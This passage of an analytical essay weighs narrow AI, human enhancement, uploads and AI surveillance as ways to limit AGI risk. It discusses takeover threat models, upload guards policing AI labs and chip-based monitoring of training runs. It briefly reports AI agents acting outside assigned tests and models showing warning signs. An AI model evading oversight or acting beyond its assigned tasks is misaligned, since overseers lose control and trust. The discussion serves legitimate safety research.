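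Yudkowsky did not take GPT-3's fluency as a sign of scientific talent. He was willing to call it superhuman at rearranging sentences about economics, but thought this had even less to do with science than a calculator's perfect arithmetic. A later model might debate an economics professor competently, but he would not count that as science if the model was repeating points it had read. He also has a low opinion of much published research, so a narrow AI that got its papers past reviewers would not have changed his mind. Ngo remarked that this made it hard to find a test on which they would predict different results.

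In Yudkowsky's view, science consists of some very shallow steps, many medium ones and an occasional very deep one. A discovery needs all of them, so an AI that can do only nine steps in ten can't make the discovery alone. Ngo had argued earlier in the session that people would do whatever AI could not, and a weak pivotal act would rely on this division of labour. Yudkowsky agreed that such partnerships would exist and make money, but expected them to achieve only "marginally new things that depend on doing one thing humans can't do".

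Ngo asked which mental steps inventing nanotechnology would require. Yudkowsky answered that the inventor would have to discard generalisations that had guided its earlier answers, find new ways to represent the problem, decide which questions to ask, and plan how to answer them. It would have to do this in unfamiliar domains, where a billion practice examples would be impractical to simulate. He then asked of a system that powerful, "why is it not also noticing that the world contains humans?", and why it would not notice itself. Giving an AI a narrow job does not by itself make it safe once it understands that it exists and that people can switch it off.

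Ngo suggested that AlphaFold, the protein-folding program, does only a very small part of such work, because it can't form new abstract concepts. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that it lacks any machinery for inventing or using concepts. Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but still expected people to find clever ways of using narrow systems "so that they can do more and more work". For instance, if a problem has too few simulations to learn from, researchers might train a second narrow system to help.

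Yudkowsky replied that a civilisation with too few real examples to train its AI also has too few to train an AI that generates more. This is a good objection when there is hardly any data, but too strong as a general rule. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 partly on structures predicted by an earlier version of the program, after filtering out low-confidence predictions. These artificial examples improved the program because about half a century of laboratory work had already supplied enough real ones.

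They also disagreed about how discoveries happen. Ngo described two possibilities. In one, a scientist pursues a goal throughout, choosing hypotheses and ways to test them. In the other, the important part is a flash of insight from pattern-matching that has little to do with consequences in the world, and an AI could supply such flashes without wanting anything. Yudkowsky said the first was true and the second false, because flashes of insight come to people who are already looking in the right places. Ngo thought humans might work this way only because evolution had never optimised them for science.

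Nate Soares, who moderated the discussion, thought two questions divided the participants. One was whether deep generality is a real property that quickly turns an AI from harmless to frightening. The other was how easily politics or harmless AI could end the acute risk period.

Enhancement may take less of the deep thinking that Yudkowsky lists than nanotechnology does, because biologists can study and copy a process that already exists. Every fertile person's body puts the right epigenetic marks on eggs or sperm, whereas nobody has ever seen a molecular factory of the kind Yudkowsky has in mind. The brain is likewise a working example for anyone who wants to build an upload. However, biologists learn how living things work mostly through experiments, and some of those have to wait for a monkey pregnancy, which an AI can't shorten.

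### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky gives a more general reason to doubt narrow AI in point 8 of MIRI's revised text of *AGI Ruin*. Developers cannot build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because every method of driving a red car also works on a blue one. Training produces the method that is best and easiest to find, even if that method also works on tasks the developers want to rule out.

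Passive safety depends on what an AI can do, regardless of what it is willing to do. Developers could train the AI to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to drive them, so its safety would depend on the refusal holding. Such an AI would be at best aligned rather than passively safe.

Point 8 is obviously true of cars, because a car's color doesn't affect how to drive it. But this doesn't show which scientific skills are related in the same way. AlphaFold, for example, can predict protein structures but can't outwit people. Yudkowsky's argument also requires that inventing new biology and outwitting people use largely the same method. He may be right, but the car analogy assumes this without proving it.

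*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reports how eight members of the team rated each of Yudkowsky's points. Point 8 was among those they agreed with most. Points 5 and 7, which reject narrow AI and weak pivotal acts, were among the most controversial. One member thought narrow AI could help people cooperate. Another thought there might be an engineering solution that doesn't need much general-purpose agency, the ability to pursue goals across many kinds of situation. Two others said researchers should treat using "somewhat-narrow systems" as a problem to solve, not as something they could simply do. The group was small and did not represent DeepMind, but its answers show that a person can accept point 8 and still have hopes for narrow AI.

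Some experimental evidence suggests that developers can leave a dangerous ability out of a model. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) describes *Deep Ignorance*, a study by the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. The researchers removed material related to bioweapons from a language model's training data, using safe stand-ins for the dangerous facts. This safeguard was harder to undo than ones added after training, and it did not noticeably reduce the model's overall performance.

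This counts against a broad reading of point 8 as a claim that every useful ability brings the dangerous ones with it. It counts less against what Yudkowsky wrote, because he was writing about methods of solving problems and the researchers removed facts. A model that has never read about a pathogen can still reason about it once somebody supplies the facts, and a clever enough model might work out some of them.

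### How much AlphaFold helped

AlphaFold is the best-known success of narrow AI in science, and economists have measured its effects in detail. A protein's shape determines what it does, and finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts it from the protein's chemical sequence, almost for free. DeepMind released the program in 2021, and later released a free database of about 200 million predicted structures with a European partner. Google DeepMind (2025) counts more than 35,000 papers that cite AlphaFold.

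Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight* gives the example of a laboratory studying zebrafish reproduction that had found an important protein but lacked the expertise to determine its structure. Before AlphaFold, its scientists would have had to wait for someone else to determine it. Instead, they used AlphaFold's prediction to plan further experiments on what the protein does, and published the work in *Cell*, a leading biology journal.

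Such help increases published research less than one might expect. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared researchers who built on AlphaFold with similar structural biologists who did not. The AlphaFold group submitted 45 to 49 percent more experimentally determined structures, so experiments were still worth doing. But these researchers published only 2.5 percent more papers, and their laboratories 5.1 percent more. The comparison adjusts for differences in earlier careers, though the researchers who took up AlphaFold may still have been more energetic to begin with.

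*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that the field as a whole determined protein structures at nearly the same rate after AlphaFold as before. There was a larger change in which proteins researchers studied. Basic research on proteins without a known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins that had one. According to NBER's summary of the paper, *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), only about 8 percent of the proteins in a large curated database had an experimental structure before AlphaFold, so research on many proteins stood to benefit.

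Experimenters also use the predictions as a first guess when they turn X-ray measurements into a structure. By the end of 2024, more than half of the new structures with no solved relative began from an AlphaFold prediction. But Hill and Stein found no sign that early drug research on the newly predicted proteins had increased. Their explanation, as NBER reports it, is that biologists first have to show that a protein matters in a disease, which AlphaFold does not do.

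Mohnen and Gans (2026) are less encouraging about work on unsolved proteins. They estimate that, for proteins AlphaFold covers well, experimental deposits rose by 41 percent and follow-up deposits on proteins scientists had already studied rose by 64 percent, but the number of first structures of unsolved proteins did not rise. This is hard to reconcile with Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's finding that AlphaFold's users worked on more unusual proteins. Some of the difference may arise because Mohnen and Gans compare proteins, while Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compare researchers.

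AlphaFold removed an obstacle that had held up biologists for decades, and five years later the measured gains are mostly between a few percent and about 50 percent. This is close to Yudkowsky's prediction that AI before AGI would do one thing people can't and change things modestly as a result. Ngo can fairly reply that one program is a small sample, and that a dozen such programs working on successive obstacles might speed up a field a great deal. But someone would have to find a dozen obstacles suited to such programs.

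Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that AI can enable progress when it is applied to a clearly defined bottleneck for which data already exist. Parts of enhancement research meet this description. AlphaGenome, which DeepMind announced in 2025, predicts how a change in a stretch of DNA would affect gene activity. Its predictions could help researchers identify which of several neighbouring variants affects the brain, and so which one to edit. It is a narrow system and poses no obvious risk of AI takeover. But nobody can train a program to predict how intelligent a person with 500 edits would be, because no such people exist to provide training data.

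### What AI tracing leaves to do

Uploading research provides the second case of narrow AI helping. Before computers could trace neurons, biologists followed each fibre by eye through thousands of photographs. The roundworm's 302 neurons took a small team more than a decade. At that pace, the fruit fly's brain would have taken over 4,000 years, though this comparison exaggerates the gain from AI because the worm's biologists also had to cut and photograph the animal and develop the method.

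People spent about 33 person-years proofreading the AI's tracing of the fly's brain, according to the collaboration that published the map. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is just under half an hour for each of the fly's 140,000 neurons. At the same rate, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 16,500 person-years, and a human brain about 20 million. These figures will fall substantially if the newest programs make as few errors as Zanichelli and colleagues report.

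Tracing neurons suits narrow AI for the same reasons that predicting protein structure does. The task is clear, the proofreaders' corrections supply more training data, and some errors are easy to spot. For example, a traced neuron with two cell bodies must be two neurons that the program joined by mistake. The program doesn't need to know anything about people or what the neurons are for, so it is about as passively safe as an AI can be.

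But the result is a wiring diagram, and the largest gap in uploading is knowledge of how the neurons behave. To train a program that infers behaviour from structure, researchers would need measurements of both in many neurons. The 75,000 or so mouse neurons from the MICrONS project are a start, but AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, which held more than twice as many structures. Each of those structures was also a fairly complete description of a protein's shape, while a recording of a neuron shows only what it did while the mouse watched a screen. If researchers did gather enough data, the program might also reveal how brains learn, which is the knowledge that makes neuromorphic AI dangerous.

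### Mathematics, biology and hacking since 2025

In 2021, Ngo predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". He expected mathematics to need some new techniques, though fewer than the move from chess to Go had needed. Yudkowsky also thought mathematics was shallower than science. He noted that AI had mastered Go but not mathematics. Still, he said he would be astonished if keeping up with the most advanced mathematics were harder than developing nanotechnology.

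The first big success was close to what Ngo had in mind. DeepMind trained AlphaProof much as it had trained its Go programs, by having it attempt enormous numbers of proofs that a computer could check. Together with a second program for geometry, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. A year later, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and DeepMind solved five of that year's six problems, writing their proofs in ordinary English.

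General systems have led since then. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from the research institute Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best AI scored about 5 percent on its top tier in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version in September 2026. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many come with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. Outsiders can't yet test what else this model can do.

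Ngo was therefore right that AI could do mathematics early, before anyone lost control of the world. It is less clear that the AI does it shallowly. Yudkowsky was pretty sure that GPT-4 would not write reasonable, correct scientific papers, and his answer for GPT-5 was "largely 'nope'". He then considered whether people could do it by using shallow systems in any way at all within five years, a period that ended in autumn 2026. He could not rule out a system that did science by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute, but if one succeeded, he would suspect that its shallow patterns had added up to something deep.

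That last step makes his view compatible with almost any result, because he can call a language model shallow if it fails at science and deep if it succeeds. His view would be easier to test if he could measure depth separately from success. He was wrong, or at least too confident, if he meant that models descended from GPT-3 would contribute nothing correct and new by 2026. He can reply that today's models also learn by trial and error on hard problems, which GPT-3 did not, and that mathematics is a special case. A computer can check a proof in seconds, so an AI can fail a million times with little loss, which isn't possible in biology.

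The results in biology are much more modest. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude, its general AI model, had helped discover a new enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, people had done much of the work, perhaps including deciding where to look. This is compatible with both Ngo's picture, in which people and AI fill each other's gaps, and Yudkowsky's, in which AI can't yet take the deep steps.

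There is similar evidence from computer science. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, and later models are stronger.

The AI systems that advanced in mathematics also gained dangerous skills, and they cannot be called passively safe. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra, which nearly completed FrontierMath's top tier, was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest on its risk scale (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents in which their AI agents acted outside their assigned tests.

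This evidence favours Yudkowsky on the question that matters most for weak pivotal acts. The strongest scientific AI is general, can hack, and has knowledge of people and itself. The evidence does not prove that these skills are inseparable, because companies trained the models on programming and on text about people, partly for commercial reasons. AlphaProof became good at mathematics without learning to break into computers. But general models soon overtook it, and point 8 is about which methods are best and easiest to find, so it can be true even if narrow methods are possible.

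### An AI that knows only biology

MIRI itself accepts that someone might deliberately build a narrower AI scientist. Its *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* describes a hypothetical single international project, with all other frontier AI development banned. A weak AI would read medical papers and translate the facts into a special-purpose language. The project would then train a new AI on those facts alone, so that it would learn nothing about human psychology, programming or the wider world. The translation is necessary because ordinary papers also contain clues about the people who wrote them.

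The project would have to stop at the first warning sign. MIRI says that Claude 3 Opus, a language model from 2024, already showed such signs routinely. An AI trained only on medicine might get further, and MIRI thinks it might find cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing before showing any. It could not keep improving safely forever, because general intelligence helps with some medical problems, and an AI that keeps getting better at them will eventually infer what the world outside its data is like. MIRI claims that some subjects make an AI dangerous sooner than others, and lists programming, AI research, human psychology and game theory among the worse ones.

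Enhancement is a biology problem, and probably one of the safer subjects for an AI to work on. An AI that could cure diseases of ageing might also discover how to restore epigenetic marks. The note is therefore hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's unqualified claim in point 7 that no weak pivotal act exists, since such an AI might supply the science for enhancement while still too weak to do harm. Uploading would be a less safe subject, because an AI that learns how human brains work is learning about both people and minds.

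MIRI does not recommend the project. It calls the idea extremely dangerous, does not expect it to work in practice, and says it would trust at most about ten people to run it. It complains that AI companies respond to a warning sign by trying one patch after another until the sign disappears. The project also assumes unlimited time and no competitors, so it could not help a developer who has to act before a rival catches up.

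## What smarter or faster researchers would achieve, and whether they could be trusted

If biologists or neuroscientists produce enhanced or uploaded researchers while there is still time to act, with or without an AI's help, those researchers might solve alignment, so that somebody could safely build a powerful AGI. Or they might leave alignment unsolved for now and keep everyone else from building a dangerous AGI. Solving alignment takes long, connected thought and excellent judgement, while policing the world's AI projects mostly takes many reliable workers.

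### Why Yudkowsky thinks ordinary researchers would fail

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he was not calling any of alignment's difficulties impossible for people with a hundred years and unlimited retries. Yudkowsky (2023) was more pessimistic, in a post that opens "I no longer believe that this civilization as it stands would get to alignment". He wrote that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would not be enough without intelligence augmentation first, because today's academic institutions are "not able to tell whether or not alignment work is real or bogus."

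The two statements are compatible, because being able to try again makes up for poor judgement. Researchers who can fail safely don't have to know in advance which of their ideas are wrong. Yudkowsky thinks the first failure with a powerful AGI kills everyone, so researchers would have to recognize their wrong ideas before trying them.

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain what smarter people would add. Alchemists believed they were learning to turn lead into gold, and they lacked the skill to tell this feeling from real knowledge. Einstein, by contrast, worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before anyone could observe the clocks on satellites drifting. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice when they were rationalising,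 and would stop expecting ideas to work when they won't. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would not be systematically overconfident.

This hope depends more on self-knowledge than on brilliance, and it isn't clear that the two go together. Isaac Newton was about as brilliant as anyone in history, yet he spent many years on alchemy. Perhaps someone much smarter than Newton would have realized that alchemy didn't work, but we have no such person to test this on.

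Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has argued with Yudkowsky about strategy for two decades, thinks MIRI is overconfident about how hard alignment is. He doubts anyone can be so sure this far ahead. In his view, MIRI made the opposite mistake around 2011, when it was too sure it could solve the problem quickly by itself. Dai puts the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about one half. He thinks disaster is about as likely even if alignment succeeds, since people might use AI badly or act on bad philosophy. He does not object to enhancement, and recalls in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that he suggested in 2004 that MIRI look into intelligence amplification.

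Another critic thinks ordinary people might solve alignment within ten years. By his count, only 10 to 20 people have tried an original approach, and many of them share the same basic assumptions. He also claims that a field can look hopeless shortly before a breakthrough. The history of physics supports this claim, since physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought carried light, until Einstein showed in 1905 that they could do without it. But the example also supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because Einstein was exceptionally intelligent.

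Even Soares is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about how hard alignment itself is. He has described it as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, and says he has little hope because almost nobody works on the hard parts. If he is right, money and better-chosen projects might achieve some of what Yudkowsky expects from enhancement. Yudkowsky doesn't derive his figure of 30 to 50 years from anything, and it is best read as a measure of his pessimism.

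His reason for the figure is also a problem for enhancement. If today's institutions can't tell real alignment work from bogus work, they can't verify that enhanced researchers have solved alignment. The researchers could earn some trust by being right about questions with checkable answers, but everyone else would still have to take their word on alignment, the question that matters most.

### Whether smarter people would work on safety at all

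Steven Byrnes raised a more basic objection in a reply to Dai. Most existing geniuses don't work on alignment, and he thinks geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI. He argued that more geniuses would speed up both kinds of research, so humanity would reach the same outcome sooner. He described his reply as about three-quarters his honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy.

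*HIA and X-risk part 1* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) gives several reasons to expect human intelligence amplification (HIA) to help AI safety more than it helps recklessness. Benson-Tilsen, who works on HIA himself, argues that good outcomes require more ideas than bad ones. For example, anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but only a trained surgeon can help the patient by doing so. People who merely want to build a powerful AI can also learn from their failures until one of them succeeds, whereas people who want to build a safe one may get only one attempt and have to rely on theory.

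He also expects smarter AI developers to be more afraid of what they are building. Similarly, people who understand exponential growth are alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic, while others wait until the hospitals fill up. Today's developers would find it harder to keep up their morale if many people who were obviously smarter than them said that AGI was too dangerous to build.

Byrnes doesn't see this pattern among the people he knows of, and intelligence and good decisions about AI risk seem more or less independent to him. He adds that a few thousand geniuses would not automatically be in charge, since millions of people are already smarter than the politicians and chief executives who make the decisions. Parents might one day be able to select embryos for a truth-seeking personality as well as intelligence, but the science for that doesn't exist, and he sees no reason why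 most parents would want to.

Benson-Tilsen also makes a general argument, which philosophers call the reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people stupider would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so making people smarter would probably reduce the danger. The first step is the weak point, because if Byrnes is right, a stupider world would reach the same disaster later, and people who expect a disaster might well prefer that.

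Byrnes's objection seems strong against enhancement that anyone can buy, but much weaker against enhancing or uploading a few people who already work on alignment, because the sponsors would know what these people cared about before choosing them. Dai argues, however, that a small team can't be sure it has found every hidden flaw in its design for a safe AGI, so only a reckless team would switch the AGI on. He was writing about MIRI's plans of around 2013, but a small team of geniuses would face the same choice, though with better odds of finding the flaws.

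### A thousand years of thought

Uploads could have far more time than enhanced people. A common sketch of the plan is to upload some trustworthy people and let them think for 1,000 subjective years, meaning years as the uploads experience them. How long this takes on the calendar depends on their speed:

subjective time = speed × calendar time

The table shows how this applies to the plan and to the six-month to two-year lead that Yudkowsky expects the first AGI developer to have.

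| Speed compared with a person | Calendar time for 1,000 subjective years | Subjective time in six months | Subjective time in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 years | 6 months | 2 years |
| 10 | 100 years | 5 years | 20 years |
| 100 | 10 years | 50 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 500 years | 2,000 years |
| 10,000 | About 5 weeks | 5,000 years | 20,000 years |

At 10 times human speed, uploads would need a century to do the plan's 1,000 years of thinking, and a rival two years behind would ruin the plan. At 1,000 times human speed they would need one year, which fits within a two-year lead but not a six-month one. Speeds in between might still be useful if alignment needs less than 1,000 years of thought. At 100 times human speed, for example, uploads could do 50 years of work in six months.

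A developer whose computers can't run an upload that fast might run many copies at a lower speed. A thousand copies at normal speed need about as much computing as one copy at 1,000 times normal speed, and they provide the same total hours of work. But the copies would not get nearly as far on most hard problems, because some ideas depend on earlier ones. For example, nobody could have started on general relativity before special relativity existed, however many physicists were available.

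Computer scientists have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence and N equal workers share the rest perfectly, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose that alignment would take one person 1,000 years and that a fifth of the work has to happen in sequence. A thousand copies at normal speed would need 200 years for that fifth and less than a year for the rest. A single copy at 1,000 times normal speed would finish everything in a year. Nobody knows how much of alignment work is sequential, but the share is probably large if the problem needs new basic concepts. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy* makes the same point about research on intelligence, where "sequential progress can barely be sped up with more bodies." It adds that many new AI researchers think alike. Copies of one person would think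 even more alike, and would presumably overlook the same things.

Copies that have learned different things may also be hard to merge into one mind that knows it all, as the economist Robin Hanson points out in *Shulman On Superorgs*. A thousand copies of a great mathematician, each trained in a different field, would make a superb faculty, but they would have to explain their discoveries to one another, as professors do now.

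Fast uploads would also have to wait for the rest of the world. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would wait 250 subjective years for the result of an experiment that took three months to train an AI. Uploading would therefore help most with pure theory. Yudkowsky thinks the first attempt depends on this kind of work, but it is also where people most easily fool themselves.

### Thousands of fast guards

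In June 2022, Bensinger suggested under Critch's post that a developer could use an AGI to make thousands of fast copies of its best thinkers. The copies would police the world's AI projects, stepping in locally before any project did something dangerous. He wanted an act that was easier to align and less destructive than melting the world's GPUs.

Large numbers are an advantage here because different copies can watch laboratories in Shanghai and London at the same time. A thousand copies at 100 times human speed could do as much reading and analysis as 100,000 people. The guards also don't have to solve alignment, which is a harder problem. As long as they do their job, the world stays safe and other researchers, perhaps other uploads, can take their time to solve it.

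MIRI seems to have had a similar division of labour in mind. A commenter under Dai's essay recalls that when the institute adopted its plan for a minimal AGI, around 2016, it expected a team of "probably-uploads" to solve the full problem once the world was stable and they didn't have to race anyone.

Bensinger's proposal is only a few sentences long. It requires an AGI, so it is not a weak pivotal act. He doesn't say what the copies would do if a government kept them out of its data centres, and thinking quickly would not let them see what was happening inside. "Locally intervene" might mean a phone call, a cyberattack or a bomb. The act is more precise than melting every GPU, but whether it is gentler depends on how often the copies would have to use force and who gives them their orders.

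In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) imagines two hostile states that want to ban a dangerous technology but will not let each other's inspectors in. Each state contributes copies of uploads it trusts to a joint inspection team. The team runs inside a program that protects it from tampering and whose code anyone can read. The inspectors can send only short, public messages, so that nobody can hide a code in them, and any inspector can raise the alarm. The program regularly resets the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they forget any secrets they have seen, a guarantee that human inspectors cannot offer. But both governments would have to consent, and each would need uploads that it trusted completely.

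### Whether enhanced people would keep their values

The case for trusting enhanced people is that they start out human. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from the same website as Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, describes humans as "pre-aligned", meaning that they already share basic motives and values. Some very smart people are very altruistic, and people can tell, at least to some extent, who is kind and who is only pretending, which nobody can yet do with an AI.

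A reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview of enhancement methods objected that enhancement leaves the hard part of alignment unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a mind, human or AI, more intelligent while keeping its preferences the same. The reader would worry less if enhancement only made people think faster.

Others use the objection to accuse Yudkowsky of inconsistency. He distrusts an AI because nobody can take it apart and work out what it will do, but nobody can do that with a brain either. The same ignorance would also be a reason to fear a person with an IQ of 300 who still has the ordinary human appetite for status. And anyone who believes that people can become much smarter without becoming worse has one less reason to think that AI systems can't.

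The usual reply is that behaving well is different from meaning well. Developers have trained today's language models to produce answers that people like, but the process that produces them may have nothing to do with caring about anyone. A kind person helps others at least partly because he cares about them. If a treatment makes him smarter without radically rearranging his brain, he will probably still care, and will be better at helping.

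The reply explains why a person and an AI that behave equally well don't deserve equal trust. It partly assumes what is in dispute, since critics of MIRI think training may give an AI something like real concern for people. Its strength also depends on how far the enhancement goes. Very intelligent people within the normal range are recognisably like everyone else, but they are weak evidence about anyone far above it. In discussing a scheme to breed people nicer than anyone has ever been, Yudkowsky warned that breeders who select for one trait get others along with it. He said something strange would happen to such people, because human psychology did not evolve for it. The same worry applies to breeding for an IQ of 205, the target Benson-Tilsen has proposed.

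In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares therefore ask only that the researchers be smart enough to design a safe superintelligence, not that they become one. The researchers should be visibly altruistic from the start, become smarter slowly, and work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it is "entirely reasonable" to worry that such people might seize power, but think this would be easier to prevent than a disaster with an AI that nobody understands.

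The methods differ in how well they meet these conditions. Children born from selected embryos would carry ordinary human genes and grow up among ordinary people, who would have 20 years to get to know them. An adult who volunteered for treatment or uploading could already have a record of kindness. But an upload that ran for 1,000 subjective years would have lived longer than any human, in surroundings no human has ever known, and might change a great deal even if nobody altered its software. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* still regards an upload as mostly aligned, but warns that it would be both very powerful and disconnected from humanity. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) is more sceptical and finds it not obvious that emulations would be more trustworthy than AI.

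### Copies that act as one

An upload's owner can guard against changes in its values by saving its state and returning to it later, which is impossible with a living person. In Shulman's scheme, the owner tests one upload's loyalties thoroughly by putting copies of it through staged temptations and inspecting the software while it runs. The owner then makes as many copies as needed from the same saved state, and deletes and replaces each one after a short period of work, before its values have time to change.

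Resetting uploads to a saved state suits guards much better than researchers. A guard can work a shift, hand over a written report and be reset. A researcher who has to think for centuries can't start every morning from the same saved state, because resetting removes what the researcher has learned along with any change in values. The owner can save a new state after each stage of the work, as Shulman suggests for tasks that take some learning, but that state includes any change in values up to that point. It is therefore hard to see how uploads could do 1,000 years of new thinking and reliably keep the same values.

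The scheme also needs people who don't mind being deleted, and Shulman expects to find some. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone who holds this view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts the risk of death, especially if other copies would carry on their lives.

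Shulman calls a group of related uploads that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims a superorganism. It would be highly productive, since it could start every short task with a copy of a worker at his freshest and delete the copy an hour later. If a war destroyed nine-tenths of its members, it could replace them as soon as it had new computers, so it might start wars that no human nation would risk. A government made up of such copies could assign a copy to watch each resident. Shulman writes that it could use this power to enforce a liberal constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian state.

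Shulman also fears what would happen if no authority restrained the uploads. They would compete for computing power, and those that refused risky changes to their own minds would lose to those that accepted them. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* describes how such competition could end in a world without happiness, humour or even consciousness. Shulman advises choosing and testing the first uploads very carefully, so that anyone who ends the competition is decent.

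Hanson thinks Shulman exaggerates how united copies of an upload would be. He argues that values are probably mixed up with everything else a mind has learned, so an owner couldn't simply copy them unchanged into every worker. Keeping them identical would be expensive, and constantly replacing workers with fresh copies of one saved mind would stifle new ideas. Families and firms share values more closely than nations do, and he expects uploads to follow the same pattern on a somewhat larger scale. He also thinks contracts and property rights would provide most of the benefits of cooperation without shared values.

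Hanson's objection works well against the prediction that a single superorganism would take over the economy, but it is less reassuring about Bensinger's guards. Hanson accepts that copies with the same training would find it somewhat easier to agree on values. A few thousand copies of a few people, with authority over every AI laboratory on Earth, could be dangerous without being a whole civilisation, and every copy would share any hidden flaw in the original person.

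### Whoever owns the computer

A trustworthy upload is not enough if its owner can't be trusted. The owner can pause, delete or edit it, or show it a false world. If it refuses an order, the owner can restore an earlier copy and try different arguments until a copy agrees. Shulman's staged loyalty tests use nearly the same procedure, but differ in the owner's intentions and the upload's consent.

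Critics of MIRI's interest in uploading say that an upload's owner would have more power over it than any ruler has ever had over anyone, and that nobody should create such power. At 10,000 times human speed, an upload would experience almost a week in one minute, so a cruel owner could do it terrible harm before anyone noticed. Encryption might prevent the owner of a machine from reading or changing an upload running on it, but it would make the computation much slower. The critics expect companies to choose cheap, central servers that they call secure, and to lose control of uploads about as often as they now lose credit card numbers.

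One reply is that uploads would endanger ordinary people more than people would endanger them. Uploads could think faster than people, copy themselves and alter their own minds, so ordinary humans might be unable to defend themselves in a conflict. Both dangers are real, and precautions against one can make the other worse. If uploads guard the world, an owner who can switch them off at any moment effectively rules it through them, but if nobody can switch them off, the uploads rule it themselves.

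These worries have led some of the critics to prefer biological enhancement to uploading. An enhanced person can't work in a thousand places at once or do a century of work in a few months. But she can quit her job, talk to a journalist or call the police, and if she refuses a task, her employer can't restore an earlier copy of her and ask again.

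## AI surveillance of dangerous AI projects

Narrow AI could do much of the monitoring of the world's AI projects that Bensinger wanted thousands of fast uploads to do. It could search records of chip sales, electricity use, messages and people's movements for signs that somebody is building a dangerous AGI. Banks already use narrow AI to spot fraud in much the same way. Surveillance would require less capable AI than enhancement or uploading, because the AI would not have to make any scientific discoveries.

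The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a stronger version in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). His "AI Nanny" would have surveillance powers and mildly superhuman intelligence, and would prevent the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far surpasses ours, or delay it until people knew how to make it go well. A mildly superhuman AI is not passively safe, and *Narrow AI Nanny Reaching Strategic Advantage via Narrow AI* warns that a superintelligent nanny would bring back all the control problems it was supposed to postpone. The paper therefore proposes a nanny made of narrow AI. Detecting dangerous projects is only a small part of that plan, because the nanny's builders would first need a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overrule everyone else, and would then have to control the world so effectively that nobody could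 build a superintelligence.

### From noticing a project to stopping it

Stopping a hidden project takes four steps: detecting it, finding out who runs it and what it is for (attribution), deciding whether to stop it, and enforcing that decision.

AI is most useful for detecting dangerous projects. A large training run can use as much electricity as a town, and its owner has to buy, house and cool thousands of chips. AI can compare far more satellite images, customs records and electricity bills from around the world than any team of analysts could.

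Attribution is harder, because the same chips can train a medical model or a dangerous one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that harmful and harmless training runs differ at most in their code and data, which nobody outside the building can see. An AI could help by reading a company's messages or tracing shell companies to whoever funds them, but somebody would have to give it the messages and accounts, or steal them.

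AI helps much less with deciding which alarms to act on. If a program monitored eight billion people and wrongly flagged one in a million each day, it would raise 8,000 false alarms daily, while there might be only half a dozen dangerous projects in the world. Officials would have to choose which alarms to pursue and answer for their mistakes. Enforcement would then require police, sanctions or soldiers. An AI could direct drones or break into computers, but an AI that can defeat a well-defended laboratory is no longer passively safe.

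### Inspecting the chips

Training runs are easier to watch than people because they depend on specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Shavit, then at Harvard, worked out in detail how inspectors might use this. His scheme has three parts:

- At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip saves a copy of the part of the AI model in its memory. The chip also records a short digital fingerprint of this copy, which in practice no other data could produce.
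- The developer keeps a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors check, without seeing the developer's secrets, that this training would really have produced the fingerprinted copy.
- Governments track every chip from the factory onwards. Inspectors examine a random sample for tampering and to confirm that the owner has not secretly sold any.

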